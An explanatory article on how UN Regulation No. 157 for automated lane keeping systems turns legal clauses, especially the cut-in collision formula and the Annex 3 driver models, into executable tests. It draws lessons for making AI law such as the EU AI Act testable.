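# Turning regulations into executable tests: vehicle type approval under UN Regulation No. 157 as a precedent for AI law

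## How vehicle approval works and what a legal text must supply to become a test

UN Regulation No. 157 (R157) is the international rule for cars that drive themselves on motorways without the driver's supervision. One clause requires such a car to avoid colliding with a vehicle that cuts into its lane. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), includes a formula that an engineer who knows the speeds and the gap can use to work out whether the duty applies, so a laboratory can build a test from the clause. The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but attaches no number to that phrase. To test for it, a laboratory would first have to decide what "appropriate" means, which is a decision for a legislator or a regulator.

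That difference comes partly from the subject, since speeds and distances have units, whereas accuracy means one thing for a system that reads X-rays and another for one that sorts job applications. It also comes partly from the institutions, because the treaty under which governments wrote R157 requires them to do more than state a duty.

### The treaty behind the regulation

European governments concluded that treaty, the 1958 Agreement, in Geneva. Its third revision has been in force since September 2017. The parties adopt common technical rules called UN Regulations, each on one subject such as headlamps, seat belts or brakes. There are now more than 170 of them, and each country chooses which to apply.

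The drafting body is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). According to UNECE's guide to its work, *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), any UN member state may take part and non-governmental organisations may attend in a consultative role, but only governments vote on the final text. Specialist working parties prepare the drafts. WP.29 created the working party for automated vehicles, GRVA, in 2018 by converting its group on brakes and running gear. A new regulation needs a four-fifths majority of those present and voting, and more than a fifth of the parties can still block it in the six months that follow. In the EU, according to the European Commission (2025), the final step in making it EU law is publication in the Official Journal.

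Article 1 of the Agreement (United Nations, 2016) lists what every UN Regulation must cover, including the vehicles concerned, the technical requirements, the conditions for approval and the date of entry into force. The list also includes "test methods by which any performance requirements are to be demonstrated". A committee that writes "the car shall avoid a collision" into a UN Regulation must therefore also specify how a manufacturer is to demonstrate it.

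A test method need not contain a number or involve a test track, so this obligation is weaker than it may look. R157 also requires the system to be "free of unreasonable risks", and for situations outside the prescribed tests, the manufacturer demonstrates this through an inspection of its approach to safety. The drafters still had to choose that method and put it in the text.

The parties have a practical reason to be exact. Once one country has approved a vehicle type under a UN Regulation, every other country applying that regulation must accept the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". *The 58 Agreement* (2015), by the car makers' international association OICA, calls this mutual recognition the cornerstone of the system because it spares manufacturers from repeating the same tests in each export market. It also means that when an authority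 decides what a loose phrase means, its decision affects road users in dozens of other countries. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties applying R157, including the EU.

If an authority needs to make a significant interpretation of such a phrase before it can grant an approval, the Agreement requires it to send its proposed reading to the other authorities and give them fourteen days to reply. If the replies do not settle the question, it goes to the responsible working party. Where the existing wording cannot resolve it, the working party drafts an amendment for WP.29.

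Mutual recognition works less well where a regulation refers to local law. R157 requires the car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving, and a test on a German motorway is poor evidence that it will obey Japanese rules. A proposed amendment to R157, recorded in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, would require the approving authority to consult its counterparts in the other countries concerned at least 30 days before granting approval.

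### From application to production line

A manufacturer starts the approval process by applying to an approval authority, the government body that grants or refuses type approvals. It may apply in only one country for a given type, so it cannot seek approval from several authorities at once and use the most favorable decision. That rule does not stop it from choosing an authority it expects to be lenient. The application includes a description of the vehicle. For a self-driving system, R157 also requires a documentation package that gives access to the system's basic design.

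The authority designates an organisation, called a technical service, which runs the tests in its own facilities or supervises them at the manufacturer's. The authority may also act as the technical service itself. Technical services must be free of any influence from interested parties that could affect their impartiality. As an exception, the authority may designate the manufacturer where a particular regulation provides for it, and the manufacturer then needs formal accreditation.

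The technical service must follow the test procedures in the regulation. It tests one specimen that represents perhaps many thousands of cars, and the choice of specimen could decide the outcome. The United Nations text therefore requires the authority to apply "worst-casing", which means picking the variant that represents the type under the worst conditions. The approval file includes the reasons for that choice, the measured values and any significant interpretation the authority made.

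If the tests show that the type complies, and the manufacturer has adequate arrangements to reproduce it in the factory, the authority must grant the approval. Each car then carries a mark, a circled E with the number of the approving country, and the manufacturer certifies that every car it sells is identical to the approved type. The authority reviews the factory's controls at least once every three years, and its inspectors may pick random samples for physical tests. If another country finds that approved vehicles do not meet the technical requirements, it reports this to the approving authority. That authority normally has three months, which may be extended by three more, to get the fault fixed before it must suspend or withdraw the approval. Other countries may prohibit sales in the meantime.

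The manufacturer must also report any change in the details of an approved vehicle type to the authority, which decides whether revised paperwork is enough or further tests are needed. This would not work for software unless everyone could tell one version from the next, so R157 provides for an identification number covering the software relevant to the approval.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve them in advance, but typically buys certified cars and tests them afterwards (NHTSA, 2020). Its standards must be exact even without advance approval, because the statute requires them to be "stated in objective terms".

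### What an automated lane keeping system does

R157 covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS). Once the driver switches the system on, it steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. It may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical separation between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways and similar roads. The driver can override it at any time but does not have to watch the road.

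When the system meets something it cannot handle, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. At the same time, it stops whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screen. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can bring it to a stop.

The first version of R157 took effect on 22 January 2021 and limited systems to 60 km/h and a single lane. *ALKS*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes such a system as primarily a traffic jam assistant. Amendments to a UN Regulation are either supplements, which adjust the existing version, or new series of amendments, which make major technical changes. R157 had three supplements by June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the third extended it to goods vehicles. The 01 series followed on 4 January 2023, raising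 the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowing lane changes. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can also change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, presumably because a car stopped in a fast lane is itself a hazard.

Further amendments followed up to January 2026. In June 2026, WP.29 adopted a separate regulation, now numbered 185, for automated driving systems in general (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

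The move to higher speeds came at some cost in exactness. Up to 60 km/h, R157 prescribes a minimum distance to the car in front:

minimum distance = speed × minimum time gap

A table supplies the time gap, which for a passenger car at 60 km/h (16.67 metres per second) is 1.6 seconds, so the distance is 26.7 metres. Above 60 km/h there is no table, and the car must comply with the minimum distances of the country it is in.

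The clause on pedestrians changes in a similar way. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h and whom it would otherwise strike within 0.2 metres of its centre line. At higher speeds, the system "shall implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". A technical service can fail a car on the low-speed requirement, but it is hard to see what result would fail the high-speed one, unless the car had no strategy at all. Only some of the regulation's clauses therefore yield a test, although the same drafters wrote them all under the same treaty.

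### Six questions between a rule and a test

An executable test is a procedure that any competent person can run on a system to get a pass or fail result without further legal judgement. To turn a rule into such a test, someone has to answer six questions: what the test examines, under which conditions, what it measures, which value passes, how many runs it takes, and who chooses the cases and judges the result.

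Even a simple rule answers only some of these questions. Suppose a law requires car tyres to have at least 1.6 millimetres of tread, and an inspector wants to check a tyre with a depth gauge.

| Question | What the rule supplies | What somebody has to add |
|---|---|---|
| What does the test examine? | Car tyres | Which grooves count, and whether one bad tyre fails the car |
| In which conditions? | Nothing | A tyre free of mud and stones |
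| What does it measure? | Depth of tread | Distance from the floor of the groove to the surface, away from the raised wear markers |
| Which value passes? | 1.6 mm | What to do with a reading of 1.58 mm |
| How many runs? | Nothing | For example, six readings around the tyre, with the lowest one counting |
| Who chooses and judges? | Nothing | The inspector picks the spots and reads the gauge |

Most of these additions are uncontroversial, but the rules for combining readings and for choosing where to measure can turn a fail into a pass. A tyre with one worn patch may pass on the average of six readings but fail on the lowest, and an owner allowed to choose the spots will choose those with the deepest tread. If the law required "adequate tread" instead, the inspector would also have to set the passing value, and so decide how much grip the public is entitled to.

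American vehicle law has long held that compliance should rest on instrument readings "as opposed to the subjective opinions of human beings", in the words of a 1972 court decision that NHTSA quotes. This ties a test closely to the kind of product it was designed for. The American test for electronic stability control, for example, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern. When Google asked about a car with no steering wheel, NHTSA answered in 2016 that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle if the agency had no means of verifying its compliance. The agency withdrew that view in 2020. A manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care may now certify such a car even if the agency cannot run the prescribed procedure, so the duty to comply still applies when the official test does not fit the vehicle.

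The closest AI equivalent of a test track is an evaluation suite, a fixed collection of tasks and scoring rules that a tester runs on a model or system. A simple suite might consist of a thousand questions, an answer key and a program that counts the correct answers. Whoever builds the suite decides what to measure and usually how many times to run it. But a score of 83 per cent has no legal meaning until somebody with the authority to do so sets a pass mark. It may also be unclear whether the questions resemble the use that the law covers, a problem with no real counterpart in measuring tyre tread with a gauge.

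How much a test suite can help depends on the duty. A duty of disclosure, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, is most like the tread rule, because an observer can check whether the notice is there. A duty of accuracy cannot be tested until someone specifies a task and a threshold. A duty to assess risks falls on a company, so checking compliance means examining how well the company did the assessment, though test results may serve as evidence within it.

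## The cut-in rule in R157, from legal clause to pass or fail

A cut-in happens when a car in the next lane moves into the space ahead of another vehicle. Cut-ins are common on motorways but hard to legislate for, because the other driver decides how much room is left. A ban on all collisions would make manufacturers answerable for crashes that no braking could prevent. Paragraph 5.2.5.2 of R157 therefore specifies the cut-ins in which the automated car must avoid a collision.

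Under the United Nations text of the 01 series, the duty applies when three conditions hold together:

- The other car keeps a constant speed, lower than that of the automated car.
- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it reaches a defined reference point.
- The time to collision at that point exceeds a threshold.

Time to collision is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives two seconds. The threshold depends on the difference between the two cars' speeds, v_rel, in metres per second:

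time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The reference point is the moment when the intruding car's nearest front tyre crosses a line 0.3 metres beyond the outside edge of the lane marking. The drafters had to fix a moment because time to collision shrinks throughout the manoeuvre, and a tester who chose when to read it could get almost any value. They put the line past the marking, presumably so that a car that drifts onto the paint and back does not count as cutting in.

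The visibility condition excludes cut-ins in which the other car moves sideways quickly, however large the gap. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) simulates the rule with a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.9 metres wide. A car in the middle of its lane then has 0.8 metres on either side, so it moves about 1.1 metres sideways before reaching the reference point. At a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, that takes 1.1 seconds and satisfies the condition. Above roughly 1.5 metres per second, it takes less than 0.72 seconds, and the rule no longer requires the automated car to avoid the collision.

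### Where the formula comes from

R157 gives the formula without a derivation, but school mechanics is enough to recover it. Since the other car keeps a constant speed, only the speed difference matters. Suppose the automated car does nothing for a delay of t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a until the speeds match. During the delay it closes the gap by v_rel × t, and during the braking by a further v_rel² / (2a). It avoids contact if the gap at the start is larger than the sum:

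gap > v_rel × t + v_rel² / (2a)

Dividing both sides by v_rel turns the left-hand side into time to collision:

time to collision > t + v_rel / (2a)

With a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this is the formula in the clause.

Braking at 6 m/s² is forceful, though most modern cars can brake harder on a dry road. R157 elsewhere defines an "imminent collision risk" as one that cannot be avoided by braking at less than 5 m/s², so a cut-in close to the threshold calls for an emergency manoeuvre.

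The 0.35 seconds leaves little time to react, because brakes need time to build up force. If the deceleration rises evenly from zero to 6 m/s² over half a second, the effect is about the same as braking at the full 6 m/s² after a quarter-second delay. That leaves a tenth of a second for everything else, so the figure makes sense only if the system has already used the 0.72 seconds before the reference point to detect the other car and select a response.

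### A cut-in on each side of the line

If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 30 km/h, the difference is 8.33 metres per second. The threshold is then 8.33 / 12 + 0.35, or about 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 metres. At 130 km/h and 80 km/h, the difference is 13.89 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.51 seconds and the gap is 20.9 metres. The gap is the same for a car at 60 km/h behind one at 10 km/h, because the formula uses only the difference in speed.

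To run a test, an engineer needs a concrete scenario, a traffic situation in which every parameter has a number. The table gives two for the 60 and 30 km/h case. In both, the sideways speed is 1 metre per second and the automated car holds its speed until the reference point.

| | Wider gap | Narrower gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 19.2 m | 16.2 m |
| Gap at the reference point | 10 m | 7 m |
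| Time to collision there | 1.20 s | 0.84 s |
| Threshold | 1.04 s | 1.04 s |
| Duty to avoid a collision under 5.2.5.2 | Yes | No |
| Result of braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s | No contact, 1.3 m to spare | Collision at a relative speed of about 16 km/h |

The car fails if there is any collision with the wider gap. A collision with the narrower gap does not breach this paragraph, but it may breach the general rule in paragraph 5.1.1, which requires the system to prevent any collision it can safely prevent without causing a second one. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² after the same delay needs only 6.8 metres, so it could have stopped in time. A lawyer could argue that the general rule binds that car even where the formula does not. To test for this, a laboratory would have to decide how hard the car should have braked, even though the formula was meant to settle that.

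Some evidence suggests that the formula sets a lenient standard. Alms and colleagues turned paragraph 5.2.5.2 into a driver model and compared it with several others in simulation. They varied the automated car's speed from 20 to 130 km/h, the sideways speed from 0.1 to 3 metres per second and the initial gap from 0 to 60 metres. In the lower speed range, the driver based on the paragraph crashed in 14.9 per cent of cases, against 3.3 per cent for the standard cruise-control model in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. At higher speeds, the figures were 20.8 and 9.9 per cent.

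SUMO's cars have an advantage in this comparison because they recognise a lane change the instant it begins and have no proper reaction time. Still, two models that react with a delay or keep a formal safety distance crashed in only 5 to 6 per cent of the low-speed cases. The simulated human driver in R157, discussed in the next section, did worse than the formula. Alms and colleagues concluded that even a simple real system could outperform the regulation in some cases, and could not tell whether the drafters had intended this. The percentages depend on the mix of cases, since a set with more short gaps produces more crashes for every model.

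### How the drafters arrived at the numbers

Small changes to the two constants affect which collisions manufacturers must avoid. If the drafters had assumed braking at 5 m/s² instead of 6, the gap in the 60 and 30 km/h example would be 9.9 metres instead of 8.7, and manufacturers would not have had to avoid collisions in cut-ins between those distances. Assuming a delay of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.35 would have added 1.25 metres to the original gap.

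Governments and industry were still discussing these terms months before the regulation was finished. A register of United Nations drafting papers lists 118 documents on R157 for 2020. On 21 January the car makers' association OICA and CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, responded to proposed deceleration thresholds. Two days later Japan submitted its own performance thresholds for the cut-in test. On 10 February Germany submitted a paper giving the reasons for the cut-in requirements, and on 12 February OICA proposed criteria for when a car should be able to avoid a collision.

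The working party GRVA met that week. The session report, as reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, lists "the terms in the formula in paragraph 5.2.5.2" as an open item and refers to OICA's paper on them. The secretariat revised the draft twice more during the week, and GRVA used the revisions to build consensus. The United Nations treaty register dates the finished regulation 24 June 2020. Only governments could vote, but the industry that would have to pass the test took a direct part in discussing the pass mark.

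In September 2020, OICA and CLEPA asked for a clarification. Their list of proposed changes, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020), includes the phrase "anticipated TTC" (time to collision) for the cut-in paragraph. The word "anticipated" would matter because the automated car's own behaviour affects the value at the reference point. In the scenario with the narrower gap, suppose the car detects the vehicle cutting in early and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², for the last half second before that point. The gap is then 7.25 metres and the speed difference 7.33 metres per second. Time to collision rises to 0.99 seconds while the threshold falls to 0.96, so the duty applies, though it would not have applied if the car hadn't braked. An anticipated value, presumably a forecast based on the speeds before any reaction, would apply the same rule whether or not the car braked early.

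GRVA adopted only part of the combined package of amendments from that session. The word "anticipated" does not appear in the conditions of the cut-in paragraph, either in the United Nations text that took effect in September 2021 or in the 01 series. None of the later amendments up to June 2025 listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) concerns the cut-in rule. A tester therefore still has to choose between the value the car produces and the value it would have produced by holding its speed.

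The drafters negotiated the constants for a system limited to 60 km/h. When Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, Switzerland opposed the increase, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposal at that session. The 01 series eventually raised the limit but left the formula unchanged. Some future systems may not have to meet the formula, since a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under the new general regulation for automated driving.

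### Following distance and the cases outside the formula

A cut-in is dangerous because it takes away the distance that the automated car was keeping. The table that sets this distance up to 60 km/h has different time gaps for light and heavy vehicles:

| Speed | Cars and light vans | Buses and trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s, 6.7 m | 1.6 s, 8.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s, 15.6 m | 2.0 s, 22.2 m |
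| 60 km/h | 1.6 s, 26.7 m | 2.4 s, 40.0 m |

The full table also has rows for the speeds in between, and an engineer interpolates linearly between rows. At 45 km/h, for instance, a car must keep a distance of 1.45 seconds, or 18.1 metres. At very low speeds, a car must keep at least 2 metres.

At 60 km/h, the normal distance is about three times the 8.7 metres at which the cut-in duty begins in the example. After a cut-in, the car must restore its distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless an emergency requires it. A neighbouring paragraph requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and reduced the gap below the minimum distance.

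The original table covered every speed at which the system could operate. National rules now apply above 60 km/h, so a programmer who needs a figure for those speeds must get it from somewhere else. Alms and colleagues used the same 1.6-second time gap above 60 km/h, which gives 57.8 metres at 130 km/h. That is a reasonable assumption for a simulation, but it is not in R157. A rule can also easily change when it is transcribed. Their printed formula for the lower speeds gives a time gap of 7 seconds at 60 km/h instead of 1.6, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

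Many real cut-ins don't meet the three conditions. For example, drivers often brake after moving over, so the other car has not kept its speed. R157 gives no tolerance for small variations. Paragraph 5.2.5.4 states that, in cut-ins outside the conditions, the system might not fully meet the general requirement to minimise the risk of a collision. It also requires that the system not switch itself off or "unreasonably switch the control strategy", which the manufacturer demonstrates in the audit of its safety approach. A tester can check from a recording whether the system stayed on, but needs judgement to decide whether a change of strategy was unreasonable.

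The original United Nations text also required that, in conditions it did not specify, the system minimise risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The corresponding paragraph of the 01 series no longer contains that sentence, although Annex 3 offers driver models as guidance.

### From clause to simulation file

A technical service can stage a few cut-ins on a test track. To try thousands of combinations of speed and gap, a manufacturer needs files that a simulator can run. The usual format is OpenSCENARIO, which the standards association ASAM developed mainly to describe complex manoeuvres with several vehicles. A companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the road.

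To encode the cut-in with the wider gap, an engineer would go through roughly these steps:

1. Describe a straight road with at least two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide.
2. Place the automated car in one lane at 60 km/h and the other car ahead of it in the next lane at 30 km/h.
3. Add an instruction that hands control of the first car to the lane keeping system.
4. Set a trigger so that the other car starts moving sideways at 1 metre per second when the gap has shrunk to 19.2 metres.
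5. Run the simulation, compute the time to collision at the reference point, and check for contact between the cars.

The engineer can declare the speeds and the gap as parameters instead of fixing them. According to ASAM's *Parameters*, each parameter has a name, a type and a default value, and the engineer can restrict its permitted values. For example, capping the sideways speed at 1.5 metres per second would keep every variant of this scene within the visibility condition.

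BMW's *OSC ALKS scenarios*, a public set of such files, contains 15 concrete scenarios in six groups that follow the regulation's annex on tests. Each scenario has a variation file listing alternative values, from which a program can generate more scenarios. A newer version, openMSL's *ALKS Scenario Interpretation in OpenSCENARIO* (2020), includes a command that makes the simulator esmini generate and run the variants one after another.

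BMW says it published the files partly because the regulation "leaves room for interpretation", and it hoped to agree on a common reading with its partners. Eclipse's *Port OpenScenarioEngineTest*, a software change that copies the files into another simulation project, lists the two cut-in files as "CutInNoCollision" and "CutInUnavoidableCollision". The second name is an interpretation that goes further than the law. Below the threshold, paragraph 5.2.5.2 does not require the car to avoid the collision, but a car with strong brakes may still be able to, as the 7-metre example shows.

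The files also cover only part of what the clause regulates. BMW designed them to test planning, meaning how the system decides to move once it knows what is around it. The 0.72-second condition concerns how long the other car has been visible, but a simulator that gives the system the exact position of every car does not test whether the system's cameras and radar would have detected the movement. BMW says users could extend the scenarios to cover sensors and weather.

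A successful run is also weak evidence about a car on sale. BMW gives instructions for three open-source simulators, two of which do not list the cut-in scenarios as supported. The third, esmini, comes with a simple lane keeping controller for demonstration, so a manufacturer has to connect its own system to get a meaningful result. Automatic checks can confirm that a file follows the format but not that it matches the regulation, and BMW warns that "the legal text is authoritative". One aim of ASAM's *Workflows for test engineers* is to let auditors and regulators trace a result back to the requirement behind it, which would at least make a mistaken reading of the regulation easier to find.

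Engineers can also take their numbers from real traffic. Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021), in *The ConScenD Dataset*, extracted concrete scenarios for R157 from recorded motorway traffic and published them in the same two formats. The speeds and gaps are ones that drivers chose, but a real cut-in is an irregular curve, and someone must reduce it to a few parameters. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, examine how the choice of parameters affects assessments of the kind R157 uses.

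### The six test questions

| Question | What paragraph 5.2.5.2 supplies | What somebody has to add |
|---|---|---|
| What does the test examine? | Avoiding a collision with a car that cuts in | Whether to test the whole car or only its planning software |
| In which conditions? | Constant lower speed, 0.72 s of visibility, a minimum time to collision | Actual speeds and gaps, road surface, weather, tolerances |
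| What does it measure? | Time to collision at a defined point, then whether the cars collide | Whether the car's own early braking counts towards the first value |
| Which value passes? | No collision | Nothing, once it is clear that the duty applies |
| How many runs? | Nothing | The number of scenarios and of repetitions |
| Who chooses and judges? | Nothing | The technical service, under rules elsewhere in R157 |

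Measurement error matters most near the threshold. At a speed difference of 8.33 metres per second, mistiming the tyre's crossing by a tenth of a second shifts the gap by 0.8 metres, enough to move a borderline case across the threshold. A careful tester would choose scenarios well above the threshold, where the duty clearly applies, but those are also the easiest for the car.

The number of runs is the larger omission. Because the duty is absolute, a single collision in a scenario that meets the conditions fails the car, but one clean run proves little if the system's response varies between runs. After ten runs of the same scenario without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 25 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After a hundred clean runs, it could be no higher than about 3 per cent at the same confidence level.

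## The "competent and careful human driver" turned into two computer models

The cut-in formula covers one manoeuvre under three conditions. Beyond that, R157 imposes a general duty not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Whether a collision is preventable depends on who is driving, so the drafters chose a "competent and careful human driver" as the standard and, in Annex 3, simulated that driver on a computer. An engineer runs the simulated driver through a traffic situation. If it avoids the collision, the collision counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too; otherwise, it counts as unpreventable.

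The United Nations text applies this method to cut-ins, cut-outs (where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle) and sudden braking by the car ahead. Annex 3 offers two versions of the driver, called performance models, and has no rule for cases where they give different results. Their legal force is also unclear. Under one paragraph "guidance can be taken" from them, but under another the values in the second model "shall be used". The drafters acknowledged that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that the modelled driver could not, so the driver is best read as a minimum standard.

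Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compare several other ways to define safety in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which developed the second model. A regulator could set an overall target, such as a maximum accident rate, but they cite an estimate that 100 cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to show they are safer than human drivers. A regulator could instead prescribe how the car must drive, but that could lock in a poor design. R157 mostly takes a middle course and specifies which situations the car must survive. An authority can check that fairly easily, but it can't infer much from the result about how many accidents the rule will prevent.

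### Model 1: a fixed delay, then hard braking

In a cut-in, the first simulated driver goes through four steps:

1. The centre of the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver ignores smaller movements as normal wandering.
2. The driver spends 0.4 seconds evaluating the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², on a road with good grip. The limit rises to 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front.

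Take the automated car at 60 km/h and the other car at 30 km/h, as in the earlier examples. The gap closes at 8.33 metres per second until the brakes act:

| Phase | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation | 0.4 s | 3.3 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 6.3 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 4.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 s | 2.4 m |
| Total | 2.55 s | 16.5 m |

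The driver avoids the other car if the gap is larger than 16.5 metres when that car leaves its wandering zone. More than half of that distance goes by before the driver's car starts to slow down.

In Model 1, there is also a danger of collision only if the time to collision is below two seconds, which Mattas and colleagues take to mean that the driver does not begin emergency braking before then. At the original speed limit of 60 km/h, two seconds leave enough room to brake, but the 01 series kept the same threshold for speeds up to 130 km/h. Suppose a car at 130 km/h approaches one that has moved into its lane at 20 km/h, perhaps at the tail of a traffic jam. Two seconds then correspond to a gap of 61 metres, but even braking at 0.85 g, the driver needs 65 metres to match speeds. The simulated driver therefore crashes however early the other car moved over, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

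A similar mismatch arises when the car ahead brakes. According to the annex, the model driver can cope with sudden braking of up to 1 g at 60 km/h when following two seconds behind. But the regulation's minimum gap at that speed is only 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. If the car ahead instantly brakes at 1 g, the model driver needs a gap of about 28 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the car. R157 nevertheless requires the automated car to avoid a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, which is more than the model driver can do at the minimum gap.

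### Model 2: early braking in proportion to the risk

The JRC's Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) represents a driver who anticipates trouble. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. This lets the simulated driver brake gently when a situation is only somewhat unsafe.

In a cut-in, the model first checks whether the two cars' paths are likely to cross. The other car must be ahead, slower and moving towards the automated car's lane, and the following must hold:

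sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + length of both cars) / v_rel + 0.1 s

The left side is the time the other car needs to close the sideways distance. The right side is the time the automated car needs to overtake it completely, plus a small margin. If the left side is larger, the other car would pass behind the automated car, so the driver does nothing.

This check is easy to meet. For two cars, each 4.5 metres long, travelling at 60 and 30 km/h with a gap of 35 metres, the right side of the inequality is about 5.4 seconds. If the cars are 1.6 metres apart sideways, any drift faster than 0.3 metres per second meets the check.

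The model then computes two metrics. The first, the Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS), asks what would happen if the other car braked to a stop at 7 m/s². It compares the gap with two distances, where u is the speed of the automated car and w that of the other car:

d_safe = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 4) − w² / (2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 6) − w² / (2 × 7)

In both, the driver reacts after 0.75 seconds. In the first, the driver then brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² and stops two metres short of the other car. In the second, the driver needs the maximum of 6 m/s² and stops just short of contact. Between the two limits, the metric is

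PFS = (d_safe + 2 − gap) / (d_safe − d_unsafe)

and outside them it is 0 or 1. The two-metre margin enters twice, once in d_safe and once in this last step.

At 60 and 30 km/h, d_safe is 44.3 metres and d_unsafe is 30.7 metres. With a gap of 35 metres, PFS is (44.3 + 2 − 35) / 13.6, or about 0.83.

The second metric, the Critical Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (CFS), assumes that the other car keeps its speed. If the automated car is not already accelerating or braking, its limits are

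safe gap = 0.75 v_rel + v_rel² / (2 × 4)

unsafe gap = 0.75 v_rel + v_rel² / (2 × 6)

The second line is the cut-in formula with a delay of 0.75 seconds instead of 0.35. In the example, the limits are 14.9 and 12.0 metres, so CFS is 0 at 35 metres.

The metrics determine how hard the driver brakes:

- If CFS is 0, the deceleration is PFS × 4 m/s².
- If CFS is above 0, the deceleration is 4 + CFS × (6 − 4) m/s².

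At 35 metres, the driver therefore brakes at 0.83 × 4, or about 3.3 m/s². At 13.5 metres, CFS is about 0.5 and the driver brakes at 5 m/s². Braking starts after the 0.75-second reaction time and builds up at the same rate as in model 1. The model repeats the calculation as the gap changes.

A footnote to the annex links to the JRC's software for the model, which anyone can download and run.

### One cut-in, three results

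The two models can give different results for an ordinary cut-in. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h. A car travelling at 30 km/h in the middle of the next lane starts moving sideways into the automated car's lane at 1 metre per second when the gap is 18 metres. The lane and car widths are the same as in the cut-in formula.

| Yardstick | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 8.8 m left at the reference point, threshold 8.7 m | The car must avoid the collision |
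| Model 1 | 14.9 m left when the other car leaves its wandering zone, 16.5 m needed | Collision at about 18 km/h, so unpreventable |
| Model 2 | 11.8 m left when braking starts, at most 10 m needed | No collision, so preventable |

Model 2 succeeds with weaker brakes because its driver starts reacting as soon as the other car begins to move over. Model 1's driver waits for the car to leave the wandering zone, then spends another 0.4 seconds evaluating the risk. The formula sets a specific duty and the models are guidance, so the formula would presumably prevail. Where the formula's conditions aren't met, for instance if the other car brakes as it moves over, an engineer has only the models to go by.

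The order changes with the manoeuvre. If the other car moves sideways at half a metre per second and is 8 metres ahead at the reference point, the formula does not apply, but model 1's driver has had enough warning to stop in time. In a cut-out, model 2's driver also has to wait until the car ahead leaves its wandering zone, and model 2's weaker brakes become a disadvantage. By the annex's figures, model 1's driver can stop from 130 km/h in about 138 metres and model 2's in about 144, so an obstacle that comes into view at 140 metres is avoidable only under model 1.

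### The models against ordinary motorway traffic

Mattas and colleagues tested both models against real drivers. They did the same with two simulated drivers, one based on the cut-in formula and the other on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the Intel company Mobileye. They used highD, a dataset of vehicle movements that researchers filmed with drones at six places on German motorways near Cologne.

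The team picked out the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to five seconds or less. The recordings contain no accidents, so human drivers avoided a collision in all 99, and a good model should classify them all as preventable. The formula got 14 wrong, model 1 got 9 wrong, and RSS and the FSM got none wrong. In the cases that the formula or model 1 classified as unpreventable, the real drivers had seen the manoeuvre coming, slowed down early and never braked harder than 3 m/s².

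A model that braked at everything would also score well on this test. The team therefore ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles travelling in neighbouring lanes. Neither vehicle changed lane, so any braking in response to the other was unnecessary.

| Model | Severe cut-ins wrongly called unpreventable (of 99) | Pairs with unnecessary braking (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 14 | 0 |
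| Model 1 | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Model 2 (FSM) | 0 | 15,782 |

The FSM braked in about 6 per cent of the pairs, far more often than the others. Mattas and colleagues reply that it braked gently, with decelerations spread much like those of the real drivers, whereas RSS braked rarely but hard. They also point out that a manufacturer does not have to copy the model, because its car may drive in any way that is at least as safe. Even if the model brakes too often, the car need not.

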